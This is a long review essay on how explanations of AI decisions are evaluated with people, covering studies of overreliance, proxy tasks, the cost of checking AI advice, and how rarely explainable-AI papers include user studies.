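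Rozenblit and Keil found less overestimation when they asked about facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films. This suggests that falling ratings do not just reflect people becoming more modest after a hard task. General overconfidence would have affected the ratings for these topics as well. Mills and Keil (2004) extended the research to children in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, testing 48 children in each of three grades from kindergarten to fourth grade.

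One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another cause is that people feel they already know what they could easily look up or ask an AI. It adds that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they consider its source authoritative.

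Users of AI systems show the illusion too. Warren and colleagues (2023) tested it with a system that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some users read counterfactual explanations, for example that a man would have been under the limit after fewer drinks. Others read causal explanations, for example that he was over the limit because he had drunk a lot. Users reported more satisfaction and trust with the counterfactuals, but both kinds of explanation improved their predictions of the system's answers equally, so a questionnaire alone would have wrongly suggested a difference in understanding.

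Asking people to explain a system is one way to correct the illusion of understanding, but it may work less well for AI. Cadario and colleagues (2021) asked people how a doctor, or an AI system, detects that a skin blemish might be cancerous. Trying to explain the process made people realise how little they understood it, but this effect was weaker for the AI system than for the doctor. A test question with feedback is therefore a safer check.

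### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers also have to decide whom to test and on what task. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation.

| Level | Example for the loan model | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded: real users, real task | Loan officers decide on applications with and without explanations | Whether the explanations improve decisions in this job |
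| Human-grounded: people, simplified task | Volunteers predict the model's decisions on invented applicants | Whether people can follow this kind of explanation |
| Functionally grounded: no people | A researcher counts the features in each explanation | Whether one explanation is simpler by a formal measure |

An application-grounded study gives the strongest evidence, but it requires expensive experts and covers only one job. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones people wrote for the same task, which shows how much a good explanation could help.

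Human-grounded studies are cheaper and can include more participants. Researchers can ask participants to choose the better of two explanations, to predict the model's output, or to say what would have to change to produce a different output. They can also control conditions, such as time pressure, that vary too much in a real workplace.

Functionally grounded studies are quick to repeat, which helps when a method is at an early stage. But the number of features in an explanation indicates how well people will understand it only if earlier research has shown that people understand explanations with fewer features better. Similarly, how well people predict a model's output indicates how well they would perform in real work only if people who predict well also make good decisions.

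In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim listed these links between the levels as open problems. They proposed a large grid with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, where each cell would show how much a method helped with a task. Researchers could then use the grid to look for tasks with similar needs. Each cell would require an experiment with real users, and Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that filling the whole grid would be expensive. Most researchers instead tested one link at a time.

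### Clear models and missed mistakes

The largest of these projects, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at catching its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Some saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

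The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each of 12 apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, so they had the most accurate mental model of it. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its workings hidden. Everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

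The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and didn't account for how few bedrooms there were. One apartment had three bathrooms but only one bedroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000. People who could see the formula, including the bathroom figure that caused the error, corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't.

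A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw any model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5 (0.2 ÷ 0.4). People gave the clear two-feature model no more weight than the hidden eight-feature one. This time, though, people who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

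Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that making their own estimate first had drawn their attention back to it. In the fourth experiment, they warned half of the 800 participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who did not. The warning essentially eliminated this difference, which supports the idea of information overload. A real system would have to detect unusual cases before it could warn people about them.

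Specialists can also misread explanations. Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, interviewing 11 and surveying 197, who used tools that visualise how a model treats its inputs. The task used a common dataset for predicting whether someone earns above a certain amount. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. They tended to judge the model quickly, by whether they could tell a plausible story about a chart.

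An experiment by Thorstad and Wolff shows how easily such stories form. A man in a lift moved his hands apart whenever the doors began to close, and the doors reopened because someone outside was secretly pressing the button. Most participants later said that the man had caused the doors to open. When asked for both their momentary impression and their final conclusion, they were less convinced on reflection that he had caused it. A data scientist who accepts the first story about a chart skips this reflection.

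### Predicting the model and doing the task

The apartment study found that people can predict a model well and still miss its mistakes. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared prediction with decision-making more directly. A proxy task is a simplified test that stands in for the user's real task. In this study, the proxy task was to predict a simulated AI's answers.

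Participants saw 24 pictures of meals. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer to the question of whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. In the real task, another 102 people answered the question themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time. Each explanation was either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, and people who received explanations saw both kinds.

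| | Proxy task: similar meals | Proxy task: ingredients | Real task: similar meals | Real task: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this kind | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | | | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who did the proxy task preferred explanations based on similar meals, while people who did the real task preferred explanations based on ingredients. Similar meals were much better at helping people catch the AI's errors, but the proxy task didn't reveal this. Asking people in the real task what they liked wouldn't have revealed it either, because they preferred and trusted the ingredients.

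Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. Someone predicting the AI's answer has to study the explanation, and people in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding. Someone deciding about a meal can glance at a list, assume the AI is reliable, and agree. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure mental effort in the real task. It also compared only two kinds of explanation in one setting, so it shows that proxy tasks can mislead but doesn't establish that they usually do.

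They then asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made participants pay more attention to them. If so, think-aloud sessions are still useful for finding out how people misread an explanation, but designers shouldn't assume people will study it as carefully when alone.

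### Explanations and team accuracy

In the real food task, people answered 46 per cent of questions correctly without the AI, 68 per cent with its advice and 74 per cent with explanations as well. Copying the AI every time would have scored 75 per cent, so the higher score with explanations does not necessarily mean that people understood more.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same pattern in earlier experiments.

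| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting someone's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat in a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |

When an AI is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their results, whether or not they understand the AI. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged the sentiment of beer or book reviews, or answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave written arguments for the logic questions.

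People working with an AI did better on all three tasks than people or the AI alone. But explanations did not improve performance significantly more than showing how confident the AI was. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

Suppose the loan officer's model is right on 80 of 100 applications. Without explanations, she accepts 72 of the right recommendations and 8 of the wrong ones. She overrides the other 12 wrong ones, so she makes 72 + 12 = 84 correct decisions. With explanations, she accepts 76 right recommendations and overrides only 8 wrong ones, which again gives 76 + 8 = 84. Her accuracy hasn't changed, but she now agrees with the model on 88 applications instead of 80. A study would need to report both measures, because the rise in agreement doesn't show up in her accuracy and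 might be mistaken for progress on its own.

In a pilot study with 150 people, Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting words that counted against the AI's answer. This reduced overreliance somewhat, presumably because people considered the alternative, much as they would if a contrastive explanation named it. In the main study, an adaptive version explained the alternative only when the AI was unsure. It showed signs of improving people's agreement with the AI but didn't make the human-AI teams significantly more accurate.

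### The cost of checking

By 2022 many researchers had concluded that explanations either increased overreliance or left it unchanged. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this held only for the tasks researchers had chosen, many of which took about as much effort as checking the explanation. For example, reading an AI's written answer to a comprehension question can take as long as reading the passage.

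Their theory is that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. A simplified version assumes that a correct answer is worth R, the AI is right with probability p, and checking costs c but always leads to the correct answer. Someone who relies on the AI can expect pR, and someone who checks gets R − c. Checking pays when

c < (1 − p)R

If the reward R is 10 and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, relying on it is worth 8. On an easy task that takes 1 unit of effort to do alone, people can get 9 without an explanation, so an explanation changes little. On a hard task that takes 6 units, working alone is worth 4, so people will rely on the AI. An explanation that reduces the effort of checking to 1.5 makes checking worth 8.5, and people should start to catch mistakes. If the explanation reduces the effort only to 3, checking is worth 7 and people will still rely on the AI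 unless the reward rises. With R at 20, for example, relying is worth 16 and checking is worth 17.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory by asking people to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI.

| Study | Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Difficulty of the maze | Explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes but not on easy ones |
| 2 and 3 | 340 and 286 | Difficulty of the explanation | Easier explanations reduced overreliance more |
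| 4 | 114 | Payment for a correct answer | Higher payment reduced overreliance |
| 5 | 76 | The money people would give up for an explanation | People valued explanations more when they were easy or the maze was hard |

The paper reports 731 participants in total, fewer than the sum of these numbers, so some people were probably counted in more than one study.

These results fit Bansal and colleagues' findings, since checking the highlighted words in a short review takes about as much effort as reading the review. They also suggest that overreliance is partly a reasonable choice and not just a bias. But a maze is unusually easy to check, because anyone can trace a suggested route and see whether it reaches the exit. A loan officer can't check in advance whether an applicant will repay, so an explanation can make it easier for her to verify the debt figure but not the prediction.

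Designers can instead make people think before they see the AI's advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which methods such as a forced wait before the explanation reduced overreliance. However, these methods also made people reject more correct advice, and people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

### Later evidence

These experiments used simple or simulated models, which were far less capable and fluent than the AI systems people consult in 2026. Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether the earlier pattern held for language models. Their 308 participants answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, as in Bansal and colleagues' study. People relied less on incorrect answers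 when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Noticing a contradiction takes little effort, so its effect on reliance also fits the cost-benefit theory.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse when people were less accurate. Results were worse for decision tasks than for tasks that involved creating something. Adding an AI explanation made no significant difference. This average can hide benefits in the conditions that Vasconcelos and colleagues identified, but it doesn't support the idea that explanations usually improve decisions.

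The cost-benefit rule suggests that overreliance may get worse as models improve. If a correct answer is worth 10 and the model is right 80 per cent of the time, checking is worthwhile when the effort counts for less than 2 on the same scale. If the model is right 98 per cent of the time, that threshold falls to 0.2. People would then make fewer mistakes overall but have less reason to look for the remaining ones.

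### Why the results conflict

Studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Buçinca and colleagues found that explanations improved accuracy, while Bansal and colleagues did not. In Buçinca and colleagues' food study, the AI was far more accurate than people working alone, so agreeing with it more often helped. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the AI was not far more accurate than people, and the explanations were compared with a display of the AI's confidence.

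Studies can also reach opposite conclusions because they measure different outcomes. Showing people the two-feature apartment formula gave them an accurate mental model but didn't help them catch mistakes. Someone who knows that each bathroom adds $350,000 can predict the model's output, but to correct it they also have to notice that the apartment has only one bedroom and judge that the extra bathrooms can't be worth that much.

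Participants' expertise matters, though not always in the way one might expect. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) asked ten novices and ten machine-learning experts to use three explanation tools, including one based on SHAP. Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly, while experts more often found them incomplete. With only 20 participants, this difference could be due to chance. The researchers measured satisfaction, trust and whether participants could complete tasks, so the lower ratings don't show that experts understood the models better. The data scientists studied by Kaur and colleagues had relevant expertise and still trusted their tools too much.

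Knowledge of the subject can also lead people to reject a correct explanation. In psychology experiments, most people who are told that "if there was a lightning storm there was a forest fire", and that there was a storm, conclude that there was a fire. Far fewer do so if they also hear that a fire requires dry leaves, because they can now imagine a storm without a fire. People can also think of such conditions without the experimenter mentioning them. They also discount a cause when they know of another that could have produced the same effect, as when someone stops believing that the sprinkler wet the lawn after hearing that it rained overnight.

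An experienced loan officer knows many such exceptions. If the stated reason for refusing an applicant is her debt of 12, the officer may remember a customer with the same debt whom the lender approved. That customer had an income of 40 and a score of 20 − 12 = 8, so the two decisions are consistent. But because the explanation mentions only debt, the officer has reason to think the model made a mistake and to override a correct decision. A new employee who remembers no such customer might accept the same explanation without question, even when the debt figure is wrong.

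## Why the collaboration is hard for computer scientists

In a 2020 interview with Lewis Åkerman, Been Kim said that computer scientists in this field have to deal with "non mathematical objectives", goals they would like to optimise but have no equation for. For example, whether an explanation helps a loan officer depends partly on the customers she remembers, and the scoring model contains no description of them. Mathematics can't always define what is good for people, so researchers have to test their methods rigorously and discuss the results with a range of people.

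The collaboration is hard because computer scientists usually improve a system by choosing a number that measures success. For a lender, it might be the share of past loans for which the model correctly predicted repayment. A program then adjusts the model until the number stops improving, and researchers prefer the method that scores better. Nobody has a comparable measure of how well an applicant understands why they were refused.

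### Substitutes for understanding

Researchers can instead optimise something measurable that should correlate with understanding. A common choice is sparsity, which means mentioning as few features as possible. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found dozens of papers that measured explanation size automatically.

The refused loan shows what such a measure leaves open. Compared with the average applicant, the woman lost 5 points for income and 2 for debt, a gap of 7. A program could decide which of these contributions to show her by minimising

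points left unexplained + λ × number of features shown

where λ is the price of each extra feature.

| Features shown | Points left unexplained | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 3 | Total if λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Income | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Debt | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The program shows both features if λ is 1, only income if λ is 3, and nothing if λ is 6. It can find the best explanation once λ is set, but it can't determine which λ is right. That requires information only people can provide: how much harder two features are to follow than one, and whether an applicant who never hears about her debt will draw the wrong conclusion.

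The experiments described earlier suggest that no single λ would work for every purpose. A formula with two features was easier to predict than one with eight, but using fewer features didn't help people catch the model's mistakes. People who saw 8 concepts predicted a scene classifier's output about as well as people who saw 32. Sparsity seems to help with some kinds of understanding and not others, and researchers learned this only by testing people.

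Nauta and colleagues nevertheless think the most promising next step is to build measures of explanation quality into model training. This would make the choice of measure more important, because a model trained to have short explanations will have them whether or not anyone understands them.

Computer scientists can answer some questions about an explanation without recruiting anyone. Faithfulness is the clearest case, because it concerns only the explanation and the model. In a test introduced by Adebayo and colleagues, a researcher replaces the numbers that a network has learned with random ones and produces the saliency map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't have depended on what the network learned. They found that some saliency maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines of objects. A person who saw a neatly outlined bird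 might well have found the map convincing. Failing the test is strong evidence that a map is unfaithful, although passing doesn't prove that it is faithful.

Many automatic measures are less useful than this. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties of a good explanation, and most papers that measured any of them measured only one or two. Coherence, which is how well the explanation agrees with what people already believe, was among the most commonly measured. An explanation can score well on coherence simply by matching what people expect.

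### How many papers test explanations on people

Several research teams have counted how often XAI researchers test their methods on people, and their results range from under 1 per cent to about 25 per cent.

Miller and colleagues examined the reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, which researchers in the field had helped to compile. Of the 17 papers they judged to be on topic, four used data from experiments on human behaviour, ten did not, and three were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. They report in the text that four of the 17 cited relevant social science, but their table lists five, one of which they also credited with building on it.

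Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. Only 22 per cent of the papers included a user study, and a third offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable.

The lowest figure comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, by Ashley Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They searched Scopus, a large research database, and found 18,254 papers on XAI. They then searched these for signs of human testing and read the 253 papers that matched. They judged 16 to be off topic and found a human evaluation in 128 of the remaining 237.

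A more recent survey, *Position* (2026), used a language model to classify papers and reports user studies in 11 per cent.

| Count | Papers included | Share with human testing |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 17 on-topic papers from a workshop reading list | 24% (4 papers) |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method at 12 AI conferences | 22% |
| *Position* | Explainability papers, excluding HCI venues | 11% |
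| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers with XAI terms in the title or abstract | 0.7% (128 papers) |

The figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Nauta and colleagues included only papers that introduced a method, and read the main text of each. Suh and colleagues used as their denominator every paper that contained certain phrases about explainable or interpretable AI, including any that merely applied an existing method. They read only the 253 papers from their second search.

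The 0.7 per cent is a minimum because that search was narrow. It covered only titles and abstracts, and a paper qualified only if "human", "user" or a similar word came just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The second group of words didn't include "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that said "we ran a user study with 200 participants". It would also have missed any paper that described its experiment only in the main text.

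A review of one field suggests how much the search could have missed. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) reports that 1,346 candidates remained after researchers screened titles and abstracts for user studies of explanations from real AI models. The researchers kept doubtful cases, so many of these probably dropped out when they read the full texts. But if only a tenth were real user studies, health care alone would supply about 135, more than Suh and colleagues found in all fields.

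Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7 per cent. That would still be low, but it would be close to the 11 per cent in *Position*, and the title of their paper would be wrong. Their more useful result may be that 109 of the 237 on-topic papers contained no human evaluation, although their abstracts used phrases that suggested one. Some of these papers claimed that their method was explainable by design, and others compared its output with labels people had provided earlier.

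Their summary of the 2017 count also needs correcting. They describe the 23 items as papers published at the workshop, but the items came from the workshop's reading list, and some were more than ten years old. They say that none included any empirical testing, but according to Miller and colleagues' own table, four of the on-topic papers and one off-topic paper used data from human experiments.

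Another low figure, 5 per cent, is the share of papers that evaluated their method and put a number on the result, according to Nauta and colleagues. It doesn't refer to human testing, but *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites 5 per cent as evidence that researchers underuse human evaluation. It takes the figure from a review of 381 papers, apparently the same review that Nauta and colleagues cite.

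The best estimate for papers that introduce a method at AI conferences is therefore about one in five. Nauta and colleagues found that this share stayed roughly constant from 2016 to 2020, while the use of automatic measures rose slightly. The survey in *Position* covered different papers and used a language model to read them, so its figure of 11 per cent doesn't show a later decline.

These counts also don't distinguish good studies from poor ones. In Nauta and colleagues' review, only 23 per cent of the user studies, or about 16 of the 312 papers, involved experts in the relevant field. Of the 128 studies that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some had only two or three participants. Others asked people whether an explanation was explainable, or compared it with an alternative that contained grammatical mistakes. A researcher can meet a demand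 for human testing with studies like these without learning anything about people's understanding.

### The same word in different disciplines

In spring 2025, researchers met for four days at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to design reusable experiments on explanations. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on the meeting, Dagstuhl Seminar 25142. Timo Speith told the participants that he had found nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating XAI in 160 publications, with terms that overlapped or duplicated one another.

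"Faithfulness" caused particular trouble. The report calls the word misleading because it suggests belief or trust, and instead defines "fidelity" as the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its decision. A few pages later, however, it lists "faithfulness" as both a primary and a secondary measure for improving a model.

Another speaker, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI, used "faithful" in a different sense. In his group's work, a language model writes an argument for its answer and then checks, by questioning itself, that it accepts every fact and inference in the argument. Clark says the argument doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer. If a language model made the loan decisions, it could accept every step of an argument that the applicant's debt is too high at 40 per cent of her income. The argument would be faithful in Clark's sense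 even if the percentage had played no part in the decision.

"Trust" is just as hard to define. The seminar's participants wanted to separate it from reliance, because people may follow a system's advice without trusting it. They added that a widely used trust questionnaire by Robert Hoffman and colleagues tends to include other concepts. Hoffman is a psychologist, so working with psychologists doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

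Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) started from the observation that researchers in XAI, design and law use the same terms for different concepts. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, they interviewed 14 experts about how explaining an AI decision relates to contesting it, and asked each expert to sort 40 cards into categories of their own. The cards named ways of explaining or contesting decisions.

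The word "global" has two meanings. For Nauta and colleagues, a global explanation describes a whole model rather than one prediction. For the lender, it would be the formula 0.5 × income − debt. Schmude and colleagues, discussing the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, use "global explainability" for information about an organisation's processes, design choices and reasons for using a system. This would include why the lender scores applicants at all. A developer and a lawyer could therefore agree that the lender needs a global explanation and then write very different documents.

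All this is good evidence that the vocabulary is confused, but nobody has measured how many projects failed or experiments went wrong because colleagues misunderstood a word.

### What counts as enough evidence

A joint project in Austria shows in more detail how the disciplines' habits differ. JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes how computer scientists and psychologists at Johannes Kepler University in Linz studied whether explanations help people who use an AI system to identify mushrooms. They chose mushrooms because a mistake can be fatal. The death cap resembles the edible parasol mushroom, and about 30 grams of death cap can kill a person.

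Participants imagined using an app called Forestly to collect mushrooms for a stew. For each photograph, the app listed the most likely species, with percentages, and gave an overall assessment of whether the mushroom was edible. Participants then judged whether it was edible and whether they would pick it.

The psychologists knew how to design this kind of experiment, and their approach limited what the team could try. The researchers tested two additions to the app: a general introduction to how the AI worked, and an explanation of each prediction that combined pictures of similar mushrooms with a map of the image regions that mattered. A quarter of the participants received both, a quarter received neither, and the rest received only one. Testing more versions would have meant smaller groups or more participants, so the team had to settle on one design for each addition.

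The team also calculated how many participants it needed before it started. Researchers call this a power analysis. For a simple comparison of two groups, a standard formula is

n ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. With n people, the experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size d, and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. A medium-sized difference of 0.5 requires about 63 people in each group, and a small difference of 0.2 requires about 390.

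The first Linz study had 410 participants. If half of them saw the explanations, the formula implies that the study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.28 or more. Studies that need this many people are hard to fit into the way computer scientists develop methods. A program can produce thousands of variants of an explanation by changing a few settings, but testing a thousand of them on 63 people each would take 63,000 participants.

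The explanations helped people make more correct decisions, but the introduction to AI had no significant effect. The team repeated the study at an art and technology festival in 2021, where visitors walked through an artificial forest of potted plants and branches and scanned codes on model mushrooms. In data from 328 visitors, explanations again improved decisions, but some of the earlier results about how much people said they trusted the app didn't reappear.

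Nava Tintarev of Maastricht University, a Dagstuhl speaker, said that researchers in explainable AI rarely repeat studies. Without repetition, it is hard to tell which findings are reliable. In the Linz research, the findings on decisions and on trust came from the same experiment and looked equally solid until researchers repeated the study.

The researchers still didn't know which part of the explanation had helped, so they tested the techniques separately in a third study with 501 participants. Pictures of similar mushrooms helped most. Reaching this conclusion about one app took three studies and more than 1,200 people.

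Even studies this careful are hard to combine with others. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), by a separate team in Kraków, also tested explanations of a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous. It used a questionnaire and think-aloud interviews, and focused on how understandable the explanations were to different types of participants. The other mushroom study measured decisions, so neither can confirm the other's findings.

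### Time, money and ethics

The usual explanation for the shortage of user studies is that they are slow and expensive. *Position* gives this reason but calls it anecdotal, though the Linz project makes it believable. Before the mushroom study began, the researchers had written knowledge tests with fungus experts' help, tried them out on friends and relatives, trained a model, and searched through hundreds of images for suitable examples. They later decided that one of the tests had probably been unnecessary because its results closely matched another's. At the festival, they couldn't use data from 138 of their 466 visitors, some of whom had run out of time or played the game together.

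A computer scientist who tests a method on a standard image dataset avoids this work. Creating the dataset took a long time, as Suh and colleagues point out, but someone else has already done it. The researcher can rerun the test overnight on the same images whenever the method changes. Human participants learn from the first round, so testing each new version usually requires new people.

Online platforms make recruiting faster, but Nauta and colleagues report criticism that they are largely unregulated and pay workers poorly. Experiments with people also usually need approval from an ethics committee, which takes time, although none of these accounts includes an estimate of the delay.

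Ethics also limits what an experiment can show. The Linz team wanted a high-stakes task, because people need trust only when they are uncertain and have something to lose. However, participants used the mushroom app in a game, where they risked only a failed stew. People might study an explanation more carefully if they were about to eat the mushroom, but the researchers couldn't ethically test this.

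### Where researchers publish and what they get credit for

Computer scientists who run user studies may publish them where other AI researchers don't look. *Position* notes that such studies are more common at HCI venues, which its survey left out. Nauta and colleagues' review covered twelve conferences, none of them a major HCI conference. Miller and colleagues' reading list includes four on-topic papers that used data from human experiments, and it places two of them, an early paper on LIME and one on explanatory debugging, at HCI meetings. The Linz team published its festival study in an HCI journal.

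Part of the apparent shortage may therefore be a division of labour, with new methods appearing at AI conferences and tests of them at HCI conferences. This would matter less if the test results reached the people who develop the methods. Suh and colleagues propose checking whether human studies cluster at HCI venues, but haven't done so yet.

*Reciprocal Collaboration* (Cushing, Little and Osti, 2026) reviews researchers' accounts of AI projects with partners from the arts, humanities and social sciences. Those partners complain that they rarely lead projects, that technical colleagues adopt terms from their disciplines without involving them, that fixed schedules leave no time to combine different views, and that the disciplines reward different things. Computer scientists have complaints too, since they can end up building tools for somebody else's project with no chance to pursue a question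 of their own.

This testimony isn't specific to explainable AI, and people with bad experiences may be more likely to describe them. But it fits the field's incentives. A computer scientist can publish a new explanation method, and a psychologist can publish a new finding about people. A study showing that an existing method works moderately well for nurses may not be new enough for either discipline, even if it is what a hospital needs.

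### When the psychologists join

Cushing and colleagues use the term "parachute approach" for a common frustration, in which a project brings in an outside academic to advise on one aspect but not to influence the whole. In explainable AI, this might mean asking a psychologist to write a questionnaire for a system that is already finished. If users misunderstand the system, the psychologist can report the failure but had little chance to prevent it.

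The largest attempt to organise the work differently was a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. The agency formulated it in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, 2021). According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), eleven teams developed explainable models and interfaces, and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

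Gunning and Aha accept Kim's point about objectives. They write that it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically, but that researchers have to judge an explanation by how well it helps its users. The programme therefore asked for experiments on users' satisfaction, mental models, performance and trust. The plan compared four conditions:

- the new system with full explanations
- the new system with partial explanations
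- the new system with no explanations
- a standard system that couldn't explain itself.

The last two conditions are easy to confuse, but the experiment needs both. If people do better with the new system than with the standard one even when the new system gives no explanations, the improvement comes from the model and not from its explanations.

The psychologists took part from the beginning but worked in a separate team, which included Clancey, Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller. The team reviewed the literature, collected cases of people explaining complex systems, and advised the developers on evaluation. This arrangement meant that all eleven teams could use the same categories of measurement, but it also meant that developers were already designing techniques while the psychologists were still working out what people need from an explanation. Each developer team also chose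 its own test problem for the first evaluations, which made it harder to compare the teams' results.

The separation wasn't complete, because the developers were responsible for designing interfaces and some used methods from HCI. But in 2023 Hoffman and colleagues still thought newer interpretability tools served other computer scientists better than users.

TRR 318, a German research centre, combines the disciplines more closely. The universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld run it with funding from the German Research Foundation, and its second phase began in January 2026. Its computer scientists, linguists, psychologists, sociologists and others study co-construction, in which the person receiving an explanation helps to build it. They almost have to cooperate to study this. A linguist can record how people show confusion in conversation, but a computer scientist has to build a system that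 detects it before anyone can test whether detecting it helps.

The Linz team was a smaller mixed group, and its psychologists influenced the design before anyone had trained the model. Their influence is visible in the experiments, but these measured how explanations affected mushroom hunters and did not test whether the psychologists improved the project. Nobody has compared similar projects with and without early psychological advice, so the case for involving psychologists early is based on testimony and the reasonable assumption that faults are easier to fix before a system is finished.

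### How much testing is reasonable

Suh and colleagues compare XAI to medicine. A drug company wouldn't sell a drug without clinical trials, however promising the laboratory results, so they ask why anyone should release explanations that haven't been tested on users. The comparison supports testing before release but not in every paper, because drug developers do years of laboratory work before they give a drug to a patient. Suh and colleagues also make an exception for research in which scientists use explanations to make discoveries they can check directly.

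Miller and colleagues, whose article helped start this debate, accept proxy studies in place of human experiments, especially for methods in early development, and consider purely computational problems worthwhile. Nauta and colleagues cite a warning from the HCI researchers Greenberg and Buxton that testing with users too early can kill a good idea or promote a poor one. For example, the first version of an explanation might fail because the text is too small, and its developers might then abandon a sound technique.

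Some computer scientists argue that user studies favour the wrong explanations. Ancona and colleagues think such studies reward explanations that are simple and close to what users expect over those that better reflect what the network does. This is a danger if researchers ask people which explanation they prefer, but the danger is much smaller if they measure whether people make better decisions, as the Linz team did. The Dagstuhl participants recommend testing an explanation's fidelity before showing it to anyone, which would keep pleasing but false explanations out of the user study.

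Critics also object that human participants are biased and unrepresentative. Suh and colleagues reply that computer scientists' benchmark datasets are too, and people use them anyway. The reply is fair as far as bias goes, but a benchmark has the same biases every time, so two methods tested on it face the same conditions. Two user studies may differ in who took part, what they did and how much they cared.

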